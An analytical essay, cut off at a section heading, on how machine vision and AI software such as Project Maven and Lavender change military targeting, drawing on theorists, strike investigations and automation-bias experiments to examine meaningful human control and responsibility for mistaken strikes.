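The French theorist Paul Virilio (1932–2018) argued in his book *War and Cinema* that the eye has served as a weapon since the first watchtowers, and that balloons, reconnaissance aircraft and satellites serve the same function. *Excerpts from Paul Virilio’s War and Cinema* (2012) includes his claim that a war of pictures and sounds is replacing the war of projectiles and missiles. Taken literally, this was wrong, since armies still fire shells in Ukraine. It holds up better as the more modest claim that an army has trouble aiming its shells when it loses sight of the enemy.

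In 1988 Virilio gave the name "vision machine" to a camera joined to a computer that interprets its pictures. Armitage (2026), in *Vision Machine*, separates two changes in this idea. Cameras now take pictures from places where no human body could be, and machines often record pictures only for other machines to analyse. Virilio feared that the viewer might disappear altogether. In a conversation in *The Accident of Art*, his book with Lotringer, he gives the example of a door that detects and interprets the movement of someone passing, and calls such machines an event without equal. But he tends to pass over differences such as the one between a door that opens for everybody and a machine that decides who is an enemy.

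Kellner argues in *Virilio, War, and Technology* that Virilio focused so heavily on war that he missed the democratic uses of new media. Amnesty International's analysis of the Minab strike supports this objection. Amnesty used satellite images to date the school's wall, so outsiders could check the military's account with the same kind of images that armies use for targeting.

In *Eye/Machine*, a 2001 video installation, the German filmmaker Harun Farocki used the term "operative images", now usually "operational images", for pictures that are part of a task rather than portrayals of something. He adapted the idea from the critic Roland Barthes, who wrote that a lumberjack names the tree he is felling as part of the work, while everyone else can only talk about it. Farocki's main example was the footage from cameras in the noses of bombs in the 1991 Gulf War, which ends when the bomb hits.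 He traced such pictures back to a German missile test in 1942. A television camera in the warhead sent its picture to an aircraft, where a man steered the missile with a control stick, much as a pilot now steers an FPV drone.

Television audiences also saw the Gulf War pictures, which showed bridges and barracks but hardly any people. Farocki suspected that the pictures popularised the idea of a bomb that could see, although he believed no weapon in either Gulf war could find a target by itself. He admitted that military secrecy made this belief hard to prove.

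Farocki also showed software that compared a missile's view with stored landmarks, drawing green lines for possible matches and red lines for confirmed ones. According to Harun Farocki Institut's *Which Operativity?*, the artist Trevor Paglen found it ironic that machines had already reworked these pictures so that people could interpret them. In e-flux's *Operational Images*, Paglen argues that such pictures are increasingly invisible to people. Like the coloured lines, the box around the truck in the valley is drawn for people to look at. A detector has the four numbers that define the box before any program draws it, and a drone can steer by those numbers alone. If an army stopped drawing boxes, its detectors would work just as well, but an officer would have nothing to look at and question.

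In *The Eye of War* (2018), the political theorist Antoine Bousquet describes perception and destruction as converging. On an armed drone this is fairly literal, because the crew finds the target and guides the weapon with the same equipment. The sensor turret on a Reaper holds a daylight camera, an infrared sensor and a laser designator, which marks the target for a missile (Queisner, "Looking Through a Soda Straw", 2017). Bousquet's term "martial gaze" covers every sensor that matters in war, including radar. He also describes how camouflage has turned into "signature management", controlling an object's heat, radar echo and radio emissions as well as its appearance.

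### The drone's scopic regime

A scopic regime is an established way of seeing that determines what counts as visible, known and open to attack. The term comes from film theory, and scholars of drone warfare used it to explain why a video image could seem like enough reason to kill someone.

The view from above was part of their explanation. A crew thousands of kilometres away can watch a village for days without the villagers seeing them. The crew may come to feel that they know the place, although they mostly see roofs and the tops of heads.

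The military also encouraged the belief that it could see everything. The surveillance systems Gorgon Stare and ARGUS-IS are named after monsters whose look turned people to stone and a giant with a hundred eyes. A Canadian sergeant who flew over Kosovo in a helicopter with a searchlight said the message to people below was that "we were like God". Queisner reports, however, that drone crews told researchers that using the camera was like looking through a soda straw.

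The third part was the authority of the screen. Queisner argues that images once served as records of what was there, but drone crews had come to need them in order to act, because they have almost no other access to the place they may attack. He describes a newer control station, not yet used in combat when he wrote, whose upper screens surround the crew with a wide landscape. Most of that landscape is a computer model made from stored data, with the live video in a small frame within it. The design could help crews keep their bearings, but it could also make them feel they are seeing the whole area when the live video shows only a small part of it.

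Greene (2015), in *Drone Vision*, contrasts the official language of "surgical precision" with the death of Momina Bibi, a 67-year-old grandmother killed by a US drone strike in North Waziristan, Pakistan, in 2012. He counts 185 people in the operation: 59 who launched the drones, 43 who flew them, and 83 who analysed video and other data, though these seem to be typical staffing figures rather than a roster for that day. The US government gave no reason for the strike, so Greene's suggestion that staff had tracked a phone to her home is a guess. If his figures are even roughly right, the strike killed her even though many people were looking at the images.

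### Huelss on de-visualisation

In 2024 Hendrik Huelss, who teaches international relations at the University of Southern Denmark, argued that this scopic regime is being replaced. He starts with the "OODA loop" of US Air Force Colonel John Boyd, who divided fighting into observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Observation comes first, and for most of history it meant that a person looked and then decided based on what they saw.

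Drones extended this arrangement, because a person still watched the video. But they produced far more video than people could watch, so the Pentagon began using software to screen it first. The software searches for statistical patterns and passes on the results, often as neat symbols on a map. Military planners want to link those results to recommended actions and, in some cases, directly to the action. At that point, Huelss argues, seeing is no longer the basis of knowing and acting. People who once trusted a picture because they could see what was in it are now asked to trust a result because the machine supposedly outperforms them.

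Huelss calls this process "de-visualisation" and its outcome a "post-scopic regime". He expects it to reduce human control and to create a new fog of war, made of errors and omissions that nobody notices.

"De-visualisation" covers three things. People look less, whether directly or through a screen. Software leaves things out when it selects what people will see. And enemies disrupt machine vision, for example with computed patterns that make a detector mislabel an object. Evidence for one doesn't establish the others, because an army could have people watch every frame and still face decoys, or use perfectly accurate software and have nobody look at anything.

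Huelss uses Project Maven as one of his examples. Jack Shanahan, who ran it, said it should spare people from staring at a screen for 11 hours at a time, so it was clearly meant to reduce how much they watched. The software also leaves out whatever it fails to detect. Huelss compares it with a past in which people watched the video, but nobody had reviewed some of the footage from Iraq and Afghanistan, and without a detector it would have gone unwatched. Maven also sometimes pointed people to things they would have missed, such as the person in the bushes in Somalia.

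Huelss asks whether the image still produces the algorithm's result or the result now produces the image. In the case of the truck, an analyst might see a launcher and then accept the label, or might read "launcher" first and then see one. Which of these happens can't be determined from Maven's design, because the same screen allows both.

Huelss's main case is Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2), the Pentagon's plan to connect all its sensors and commanders in one network. In a strategy summary from March 2022, the Pentagon replaced Boyd's four steps with "sense, make sense, and act". It wants machines to process data straight from the sensors, with no person in between. This is good evidence that officials intended people to do less of the looking. However, the plan still includes a commander, since its stated aim is to speed up the commander's decisions. Huelss's forecast that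 people will eventually drop out of the fastest decisions is an extrapolation, and he acknowledges that little information about JADC2 is public.

### The journalist in the Skynet files

Skynet, another of Huelss's cases, involved no camera. It was a US National Security Agency (NSA) program that searched phone metadata in Pakistan (records of who called whom, when and from where). The NSA was testing whether machine learning could find al-Qaeda couriers by the way they travelled and used their phones. In 2015 The Intercept published files about the program that Edward Snowden had leaked. The files presented Ahmad Muaffaq Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, as the person with the most suspicious profile, and labelled him a member of al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood. Zaidan denied belonging to either.

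His job is an obvious explanation. He reported on the Taliban and al-Qaeda and had interviewed Osama bin Laden. A journalist who arranges such interviews travels to the same towns as a courier and contacts some of the same people, and the metadata did not include the reasons for the journeys.

Huelss treats Skynet as a first step towards de-visualisation, but phone records were never visible, so nobody had stopped looking at anything. The NSA made this invisible data visible by drawing journeys as coloured lines on a map. This may be the more useful lesson, because such a map looks like something a person observed from above, when it is an inference from phone signals. The case also fits his point about omission well. It offers no evidence about enemies who deceive software, and it doesn't show that anyone acted on the result, since the published files describe a test but no strike.

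### Pictures were ambiguous before software sorted them

Huelss's contrast between trusting a picture and trusting a machine is strongest if pictures used to be reliable evidence. *Military techno-vision* (Saugmann, 2019) gives reasons to doubt that they were. On 12 July 2007, the crew of a US helicopter in Baghdad mistook a camera for a rocket-propelled grenade launcher. The attacks that followed killed more than a dozen people, including two Reuters employees. WikiLeaks released the gun-camera video in 2010 as "Collateral Murder".

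Defence Secretary Robert Gates replied that viewers were looking at the war through a soda straw, without context, and he also blamed the fog of war. Yet the pilots had told army investigators that visibility was good until the shooting raised dust. As Saugmann notes, officials treated the picture as good enough for the crew to act on but not for the public to judge by. Gates had a point about context, because the crew knew things the video doesn't show. That context might explain why they expected to see weapons, but they still mistook a camera for one.

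WikiLeaks also steered viewers by adding arrows and explanatory captions to a shorter version of the video. When Saugmann wrote, people had watched that version more than 16 million times, compared with 2.8 million for the full one. The Israeli army uses similar captions in its strike videos, where a label such as "Hamas rocket factory" appears on a building seconds before a missile destroys it. Without the label, viewers would only see a building blow up, and they usually can't confirm the label from the picture.

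Saugmann finds the same habit in machine learning, where engineers call the correct label for a training picture its "ground truth". The makers of one image collection settled disagreements between expert labellers by majority vote. If five experts said "rifle" and four said "tool", the training data would record only "rifle". An officer who later sees a confidence score cannot tell that the labellers disagreed. Saugmann concludes that matching images with labels is statistics and not vision. That depends on what one means by "vision", but the failure to record disagreement is a practical problem under any definition.

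He also describes Kodak Aerochrome, a film that the US military used to detect camouflage. Living plants appear pink or red on it, while painted imitations may appear blue or purple. This worked fairly well until manufacturers developed paints that imitated leaves in infrared too. The film could never separate friend from enemy. When the photographer Richard Mosse used it in eastern Congo, soldiers and houses appeared in striking colours that had nothing to do with who was dangerous.

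### More data and the wrong target

Armed forces use the term "situational awareness" for knowing what is around them and what it means. They often assume that more sensors and faster software will provide it. Suchman (2025), in *The Criminal Imprecision of Algorithmic Warfare*, argues that this assumption confuses a weapon's accuracy in hitting the chosen point with its operators' accuracy in choosing it.

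In 1969 General William Westmoreland, the US Army's chief of staff, predicted an automated battlefield within ten years. The United States had already tried to build one on the Ho Chi Minh Trail in Operation Igloo White, which Suchman describes as an infamous failure.

She then turns to Project Maven's first 38 classes of object, one of which was reportedly "ISIS pickup truck". A camera can show a pickup truck, but not that it belongs to ISIS, unless the truck carries a flag or some other marking. A detector trained on such labels would therefore present an earlier judgement about ownership as an observation. The same problem arises when people add the labels. In the genocide case at the International Court of Justice, Israel's defence team showed an aerial picture with a building marked "hospital" and a man marked as carrying an RPG. The research group Forensic Architecture found that the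 building was residential and stood outside the hospital's grounds.

In 2021 Robert Work, who had created Maven, argued for more automation. He said that people often misidentify targets in battle, so there is a moral imperative to test the hypothesis that AI would do better. Suchman calls this a leap of faith, because the software has to learn from the same flawed human judgements. Her objection is very strong for a category such as "militant", where developers may have no independent way to correct the labels, but weaker for "truck", since someone can often walk up to a vehicle and check. A sharper picture might also have shown the Baghdad crew that they were looking at a camera.

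Suchman's best evidence comes from the journalist Azmat Khan, who analysed more than 1,300 US military assessments of reported civilian deaths from airstrikes between September 2014 and January 2018. Khan also investigated on the ground and found death rates far above the official ones. She documented repeated failures to detect civilians, to visit the sites and to learn from mistakes. Suchman's conclusion that poor sensors weren't the problem goes too far, because a failure to detect civilians can be partly a sensing problem. But better cameras would not have fixed the failure to visit the sites.

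### Objections to a post-scopic era

Armed forces stopped relying on direct sight alone long ago. In 1940 British controllers directed fighters towards bombers that radar had found beyond anyone's view, and sonar operators hunted submarines by sound. Huelss could reply that a person still interpreted the radar screen, but that reply is weaker for the homing torpedo that Allied aircraft began dropping on submarines in 1943. Once released, it steered towards the noise of the propeller without anyone interpreting the sound. So the recent change is narrower than the end of seeing. Software now does some of the work of labelling shapes, for example as "launcher", across far more pictures than any staff could review.

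Even without AI, people can stop relying on looking at what is there now. NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 after American officials located the wrong building and checked it against databases that still listed the embassy's old address. The school in Minab may have been a similar case. An old record can take the place of a fresh look just as a detector can, so it is probably a mistake to blame machine vision for every such failure.

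In Maven and in Ukraine's Avengers, people still look at the images in which software has boxed possible targets, so software has not simply replaced human sight. But they can check only the frames that reach their screens. An analyst who can reject a milk tanker marked as a launcher still can't find a real launcher in a frame they never see.

Human sight was not a dependable safeguard either. Crews watching live video mistook a camera for a weapon in Baghdad and water containers for explosives in Kabul. Huelss suggests that a slower, more deliberate process could distinguish civilians from combatants much more safely. That is plausible, but the Kabul crew had watched the car for hours and still made this mistake, so more time helps only if people use it to question their first interpretation.

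Huelss's term "post-scopic" makes sense only if "scopic" refers to human eyesight. If a scopic regime is whatever determines what counts as visible, known and open to attack, then a detector with 38 classes is a very strict scopic regime, and the Pentagon has moved from one such regime to another.

### What could be checked

Several parts of these theories are ordinary factual claims, and an army with good records could test them.

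| Claim | How to test it |
|---|---|
| People look at fewer pictures before a strike | Compare the minutes of video that staff watched per target before and after the software arrived |
| The software's omissions limit what commanders know | Have people search a random sample of unmarked frames without seeing the software's results |
| Labels change what analysts see | Show different analysts the same picture with the right label, a wrong label or none |
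| Less human viewing causes more mistaken strikes | Compare error rates for similar targets with and without software sorting |

The last test would be the hardest. Commanders may use software mainly when they are short of time, which can itself cause mistakes. Investigators would also need to establish independently whom each strike killed, which Khan's work suggests the US military often failed to do.

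Records such as viewing times could not settle whether software really "sees", whether perception has itself become a weapon, or whether a post-scopic era has begun. These descriptions can still be useful if they lead an investigator to a question that others overlooked. Farocki's idea does this well because it prompts the investigator to ask whether a picture was meant for a person and, if so, who actually looked at it. "Post-scopic" is less helpful because it could lead the investigator to examine the algorithm when the mistake was in a ten-year-old database entry.

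## What the person who approves a target can check

Suppose an officer looks at a truck on a screen and approves a strike on it. The officer has control over the strike only if, had the truck been a milk tanker, they could have noticed the mistake in the time available and prevented the attack.

This standard is usually called meaningful human control. Article 36, a British campaign group, popularised the phrase in 2013, and states still disagree about what it requires. According to Ekelhof, they even disagree about whether the person should control the weapon, some of its functions, or each attack. A particular approval is easier to examine, and six questions can be used to do so.

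| | A Maven detection awaiting approval | A drone after lock-on |
|---|---|---|
| What does the person see? | A boxed object in an image, and a map with data from other sources | The target through the drone's camera, until the link fails |
| What do they know about the error rate? | Perhaps a confidence score, but rarely the share of such boxes that are right in this area and season | Perhaps the maker's hit rate, but rarely how often a lock jumps to another object |
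| What independent information do they have? | Radar, intercepted signals or a scout's report, if someone collected it separately | Whatever the crew learned before locking on |
| How long do they have? | Seconds to hours, depending on the target and the queue | About 14 seconds from 400 metres, or 72 from 2,000 |
| Can they refuse in practice? | Formally yes, but a refusal may delay other strikes | Easily before lock-on, and afterwards only by steering away |
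| Can anyone still stop the attack? | Yes, until a weapon is on its way, and sometimes later | Only while the link works |

For an officer using Maven, the error rate is probably the hardest thing to find out. CSIS reports that Palantir has shown Maven taking in detections from other companies' software, so two boxes on the same map could come from detectors with very different error rates. An officer who knew that only 8 in 100 launcher alarms in the region were right would surely treat a box differently than if they saw only a score of 0.88.

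Information that seems independent can also be influenced by the software. If a signals analyst searched for a radio near the trees because the software had put a box there, a weak signal may seem more convincing than it should. A scout who reports a launcher without having heard about the box provides much better confirmation.

The drone's pilot has to settle nearly everything before locking on, because nobody can act on new information once the link has failed.

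### How much time a day allows

The United States struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran. If one person had approved 1,000 targets that day without a break, that person would have had an average of 86 seconds for each. Ten people working in parallel would have had 14.4 minutes:

longest possible average = people approving at once × 86,400 seconds ÷ number of approvals

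This is only an upper limit on review time. Keeping ten approvers at work around the clock takes about thirty people on eight-hour shifts. They also attend briefings, answer questions and wait for files, which leaves less time to look at targets. If every target needed approval from two of the ten, the limit would fall to 7.2 minutes per person.

The limit also covers only work done on that day. Planners had prepared many of the targets in advance, so a lawyer could have spent an afternoon on one of them years earlier. An officer could also have approved a page of targets in a minute and spent the rest of the hour on something else. CSIS doesn't say how many people approved targets or how long they took, so the strike total can't show how carefully anyone reviewed the targets.

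Approvers can also divide their time unevenly. Ten people have 14,400 minutes between them in a day. If 900 familiar targets take five minutes each, that leaves 99 minutes for each of the other 100. This is sensible if staff can tell which targets are difficult. The school in Minab probably looked like an easy one, because its record still described a naval compound.

The speed at which software lists targets is a particular worry when the person approving them has another job to do. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* warns that a fighter pilot supervising armed drones while flying might overlook a civilian aircraft that the software has wrongly tagged as a threat if it lists targets rapidly. The argument concerns a possible future cockpit, but the same problem could affect an officer who approves targets while running a battle.

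### The 20-second claim

The best-known figure for review time comes from Gaza. An Israeli intelligence officer told +972 and Local Call that he spent about 20 seconds on each person Lavender marked, and handled dozens a day. According to their report, the check was mainly meant to confirm that the target was a man.

Such a check would have caught very few mistakes. The officers' account suggests that Lavender was wrong about 10 per cent of the people it marked. Most of the people it marked wrongly were probably men with loose ties to Hamas or none, and those men would all have passed the check.

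Checking fifty names at 20 seconds each takes about 17 minutes. The officer may have had many other duties, but the number of names alone doesn't seem to explain why he spent so little time on each. It seems more likely that he or his superiors thought little else needed checking at that stage.

The Israeli army replied that its rules require an independent check of every target, but those rules don't show how long anyone spent on a check. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) says in a footnote, citing the Washington Post, that reports of operators having only seconds to decide were "likely incorrect", and that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that commanders accepted.

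The footnote gives no review times, and its explanation is compatible with short reviews. If commanders decide that a certain score is good enough, an analyst may have little reason to spend more than 20 seconds on a name.

### Do people follow bad advice?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. It can make an analyst accept a wrong box, or overlook a launcher because the software didn't box it. The opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, is to reject a machine's advice even when there is good reason to follow it.

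In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Each participant decided ten times whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile, with 7 or 10 seconds for each decision. In most rounds, they then received advice and could change their answer. The researchers told them the advice came from either an AI or a human analyst, described that adviser as either thoroughly tested or still in testing, and chose at random whether the advice was right.

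People changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. With AI advice, the estimated rate was 20 per cent for people who knew least about AI, 25 per cent for those who knew somewhat more, and 16 per cent for those who knew most. The researchers conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI.

That may be right, but the participants did barely better than chance in five practice rounds, averaging 2.65 correct answers when guessing would give 2.5. Someone who is guessing loses nothing by following advice, so many of these changes can't count as excessive trust.

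AI advice also helped some participants in the study. Among those who had done badly in practice, people who knew little about AI corrected a mistake in about half of the changes they made on its advice and introduced one in the other half. For people in this group who knew the most about AI, nearly 70 per cent of the changes were corrections.

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier study who were no older than 25 and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and the comparison group in 9.0 per cent. The trials used to calculate these percentages include those in which the advice was right. For trials with wrong advice,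 the researchers used a statistical model to estimate rates of 8.3 per cent for the cadets and 18.2 per cent for the comparison group.

The result is encouraging for armies, but it is unclear why the cadets did better. The researchers suggest that military training and education about AI explain the difference, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77 per cent right in practice against the students' 52 per cent. The statistical model adjusts for this, but it can't adjust for every other difference between cadets in 2025 and students in 2022. The experiment also didn't test whether people overlook things when the software raises no alarm.

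Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, which they treat as algorithm aversion. That figure probably overstates the problem. They say they counted only advice that contradicted the first answer, but their analysis covers 1,592 easy trials from the public sample, about as many as should have had any AI advice (702 × 5 × 0.45, or about 1,580). This suggests that they also counted advice that agreed with the first answer. If so, people who were right from the start and kept their answer were recorded as rejecting good advice.

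*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) found much more deference. Its 135 participants saw eight pictures for 0.65 seconds each, marked with symbols for enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. Their first answers were right 72.1 per cent of the time. A humanoid robot, which had told them it could make mistakes, then agreed or disagreed at random.

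When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their answer in 58.3 per cent of cases, and their accuracy fell to 53.8 per cent. They still used some judgement, because accuracy would have fallen to about 46 per cent if they had been equally likely to give up right and wrong answers. When the robot agreed, they became more confident, although its agreement was no evidence that they were right.

Holbrook's team says its task wasn't a model of real targeting, but comparing it with the West Point experiment suggests why deference varies so much. The cadets could compare a wing or tail with a guide, while Holbrook's participants had to rely on a fading memory. An analyst can similarly check the shape of a truck, but usually can't see who owns it. Deference is therefore likely to be greatest on questions that the analyst can't answer from the picture.

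*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), a review of research on AI explanations, supports some caution about these results. It includes nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Many of the nine used paid online participants who had no stake in the task. Evidence of bias was much weaker when experts did work resembling their own jobs. Officers are experts with a great deal at stake, but unlike most experts in such studies, they may be tired, rushed and under fire.

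Advice can also influence how people weigh lives. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 US cadets work with a robot or human adviser for three months, then choose how to trade soldiers' lives against civilians'. About half changed their choice after the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, and it made almost no difference whether the adviser was a robot. When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of the 30 who had changed their choice changed it again. The cadets were answering a survey question, not ordering a strike, but the result is a reason to worry about software that recommends a strike and leaves the officer to think of the reasons against it.

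### Patriot and Aegis

Air-defence crews have worked with automated advice for decades. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 in separate incidents, killing three airmen. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to failures in the Patriot's tracking and identification systems, and partly to an established practice of relying on its automatic settings.

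A soldier who follows an order to trust the machine may be behaving as intended, so that second cause isn't quite automation bias in an individual. Kahn and colleagues make the same distinction, and say that commanders are responsible if procedures require more trust than a system's accuracy justifies.

In July 1988, the crew of the American cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. The US Navy's investigation found that the ship's Aegis combat system had recorded the aircraft climbing and sending a civilian transponder code, but the crew had to interpret those data. Under stress, some of them reported a descending fighter. Kahn and colleagues simplify this a little too much when they say that Aegis had correctly identified a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected the identification.

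Flight 655 might not have been shot down if the crew had trusted their system's data more, whereas too much trust may have contributed to the deaths of the airmen in 2003. Neither system used computer vision. The crews worked from radar and transponder signals and had no image in which they could have recognised an airliner or a Tornado, so they badly needed another source and someone who could challenge a mistaken report.

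### What drone video left out

Having a picture doesn't remove these problems. *Above the law* (Krebs 2023, International Review of the Red Cross) uses military investigations to examine four attacks between 2009 and 2021, including the drone strike in Kabul. Israel carried out two of them and the United States the other two. All four harmed civilians, and the militaries attributed the mistakes at least partly to aerial imagery that had failed or that people had misread.

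Another took place at Gaza harbour on 16 July 2014. Israeli forces had intelligence that Hamas fighters would meet in a compound there, and had bombed a container inside it the day before. A drone crew saw several figures run towards the container and identified them as fighters, but they were all children of the Bakr family. The first missile killed one of them, and the second hit others as they fled along the public beach. Four boys aged 10 and 11 died and four other children were injured.

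Israel said that its forces had used the drone to make sure no civilians were there and couldn't have recognised the figures as children. A military expert who reviewed the video agreed that it was very difficult to tell, but journalists on the ground could easily see that they were children. Krebs asks why the army then relied mainly on a sensor that couldn't distinguish a child from an adult. The objection is strong because even a careful viewer can't find details that are missing from the picture.

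The crew's other information was also weak. They believed that a fence and a guarded gate kept everyone except Hamas out of the compound, but apparently nobody used the drone to check. Between the two missiles, the crew asked over the radio where the compound ended, because they worried about civilians on the beach. Krebs found no sign that anyone answered, and the second attack went ahead.

Krebs argues that people's expectations shaped what they saw. One naval intelligence officer said that children and adults run differently and that he had a "feeling" the figures were adults. The only visual sign in the record was that they moved quickly, which children on a beach also do. Bias is a plausible explanation, but the investigation's findings can't prove what the officers were thinking. Israel's military prosecutors closed the case without charges, and in 2022 the High Court rejected a petition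 against that decision.

Krebs acknowledges that she studied only mistakes, so her cases can't show how often aerial video prevents them. She argues that vivid pictures draw attention away from what they leave out, and an experiment she cites, by McGuirl, Sarter and Woods, supports this. People managing a simulated emergency had live aerial images as well as written and spoken reports. Nearly all missed important changes that were in the reports but not in the images. Krebs doesn't argue that armies should stop using aerial video.

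### Each attack or the whole process

One view is that meaningful human control requires a person to judge each attack. Article 36 originally demanded control over "individual attacks". Another view is that people exercise control over the whole process of planning, testing and setting rules, and that the final approval is only one part of it.

Ekelhof argues for the broader view. She attended targeting courses and exercises, and spoke to more than fifty military practitioners. In a NATO campaign, the allies' political council sets objectives and approves broad sets of targets. A commander's staff then analyse, check and prioritise possible targets, and decide which weapons suit them. By one estimate she cites, intelligence personnel do 85 to 90 per cent of targeting, so someone who studies only the final button press misses most of the decisions.

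She doesn't claim that a long process guarantees control. Objectives can be vague, and US Air Force doctrine warns that staff who get caught up in daily routine can slip into "blind target servicing". Adding software could improve people's understanding of the battlefield or cause an unacceptable loss of control, depending on how they use it.

The two views can give opposite answers about the same strike. For example, an officer might send a drone, with no communications link, to destroy any launcher it finds in a square kilometre that scouts have watched all morning. Testers have tried the detector on local milk tankers, and the search area excludes the clinic. The drone finds a launcher and destroys it. On the broader view, people controlled this strike quite well, but on the narrower view nobody judged it, because no person saw the launcher.

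Whether the officer judged the attack depends on what counts as "an attack". The officer did judge it if it begins when they launch the drone, but if the strike on each launcher counts as a separate attack, the drone chose the target alone. Supporters of the narrower definition have good reason to resist the broader one, since someone could stretch it to cover a week of searching over a whole province.

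Now suppose an officer approves an attack on the same launcher from a live picture after 15 seconds, using a detector that nobody has tested in this region. The attack formally meets the narrower standard because a person has judged it. But the officer does not know how often the detector is wrong, so control is poor on the broader view.

Minab shows that a mistake can survive a long process. Five independent checks that each catch half of all mistakes would let about 3 per cent through (0.5⁵), but half would get through if the last four people trusted the first person's check instead of doing their own.

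An officer can't work out a detector's false-alarm rate from one bounding box, so that part of control has to come from testing. Where civilians may come and go, someone also needs to look shortly before the attack and be able to stop it, because testing can't show whether a bus has just stopped beside a targeted truck.

### Making it easier to catch a mistake

One remedy is to tell people how reliable the software is. The West Point cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the adviser was described as well tested and in 4.6 per cent when it was described as still in testing. But the researchers had chosen at random whether the advice was right, so the description made the cadets more trusting without making the advice any better. Good test results from a desert could likewise give a unit fighting in snow unwarranted trust in the software. A more useful display might show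 that 60 of the last 100 similar boxes in this area turned out to be right, as long as someone had checked them.

*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of medical decisions, cites research in which explanations made people less likely to follow wrong advice and other research in which they made people more likely to. It also describes systems that organise the evidence without recommending anything. In targeting, Maven could show an analyst the frame before the label. This wouldn't remove the bias, since Holbrook's participants also answered before hearing the robot and still deferred to it. But it would leave a record of the disagreement, which could trigger a second review.

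A second reviewer helps most when the two reviewers work separately. If each independently catches 60 per cent of wrong targets, only 16 per cent get past both. But the second reviewer may defer to the first, just as people defer to software. In Tossell's study, the human adviser was as influential as the robot. The second reviewer should therefore decide without seeing the first one's decision, and a disagreement should stop the strike until someone resolves it. Krebs recommends showing commanders where analysts disagree. This might have helped at Gaza harbour if someone had treated the crew's question as a reason to wait.

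Better software can make reviewers less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Suppose a detector gets 40 of 100 boxes wrong and the analyst catches 90 per cent of the mistakes, so 4 get through. If a better detector gets only 10 wrong but the analyst catches half of them, 5 get through.

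Supervisors can look for this by secretly adding known mistakes to the queue, much as airports insert pictures of weapons into X-ray images of bags. This is useful because people miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 7 per cent of objects when half of the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only 1 in 100 did. If an analyst approves 15 of 50 milk tankers that supervisors have marked as launchers, the supervisors know that the check is failing. They also have to include correct boxes, or the analyst could get a perfect score by rejecting everything. The software must prevent planted targets from reaching a strike order, so exercises are the safest place to start.

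Limiting the pace of targeting would give people more time to decide, but the evidence that this helps is mixed. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), a study of a civilian task, people who took longer were better at resisting wrong AI advice but also more likely to ignore correct advice. The extra time may not have caused either result, since people may take longer when they doubt the advice.

A minimum review time could require few staff. Ten minutes for each of 1,000 targets comes to about 167 hours, or 21 eight-hour shifts, though it may be harder to find 21 officers with the authority and training to approve strikes. Some launchers would also fire before anyone finished checking. A strike on a fixed building can usually wait ten minutes, so a minimum review time makes more sense for targets prepared in advance than for a launcher about to fire.

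Software could also block certain approvals, for example when the newest picture of a building is more than a year old. *Don't blame me* (2026) describes how such restrictions can make a system safer while leaving the human overseer with less control and less genuine responsibility. This problem is smaller when the restriction can only prevent an attack, because the officer can still refuse to approve one. A unit under fire might still need to override the block. At Minab, senior commanders reportedly bypassed alerts about outdated intelligence, so any override should at least require a second officer to look at a new picture first.

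## Who answers for a mistake and what the rules require

Suppose a detector labels a milk tanker "launcher" with a score of 0.88, and no check catches the error. An officer looks at the picture for 40 seconds and approves a strike, and the missile kills the driver and two farm workers nearby. Afterwards, the officer says the software labeled the tanker a launcher, the commander says the officer approved the strike, and the developer says its product only makes suggestions. All three statements are true, but who is responsible depends on what each party knew, what they could have checked, and whether any court can hear the case.

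### What the label could support

Before approving the strike, the officer had to conclude that the vehicle was a military objective. The label was evidence for that, but weak evidence if launchers were as rare as in the earlier example, where only about 8 in 100 alarms were right. The law sets no percentage at which a belief becomes reasonable, but an attack on a vehicle with about an 8 per cent chance of being a launcher would be very hard to defend.

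Additional Protocol I also requires attackers, in cases of doubt, to presume that an object normally used for civilian purposes, such as a house or a school, is not helping the enemy's military action. The United States long denied that customary law contained such a presumption. In July 2023, however, the Pentagon revised its law of war manual to instruct commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. A label from a computer vision system counts as information, so a dispute over a strike would be about how reliable the label was.

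The wrong label also distorts the proportionality judgement. An officer might accept some risk to a nearby farmhouse to destroy a launcher that is about to fire, but would accept none to destroy a milk tanker. If the detector labels the tanker a launcher, the officer expects a larger military advantage and may tolerate more harm to get it. Having the detector count bystanders only partly fixes this. If it finds 70 per cent of people in the open and its misses are independent, it will miss both farm workers 9 per cent of the time (0.3 × 0.3), and it will always miss a family inside the farmhouse.

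The officer's defence is probably weakest on precautions. How much verification is feasible depends on the time and equipment the attackers have. Looking at the vehicle's roof for 40 seconds was not enough if the drone could have flown round to the side, where the dairy's name was visible, and nothing suggested that the vehicle was about to fire. It might have been enough if a launcher had fired from the same road ten minutes earlier.

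### The officer and the commander

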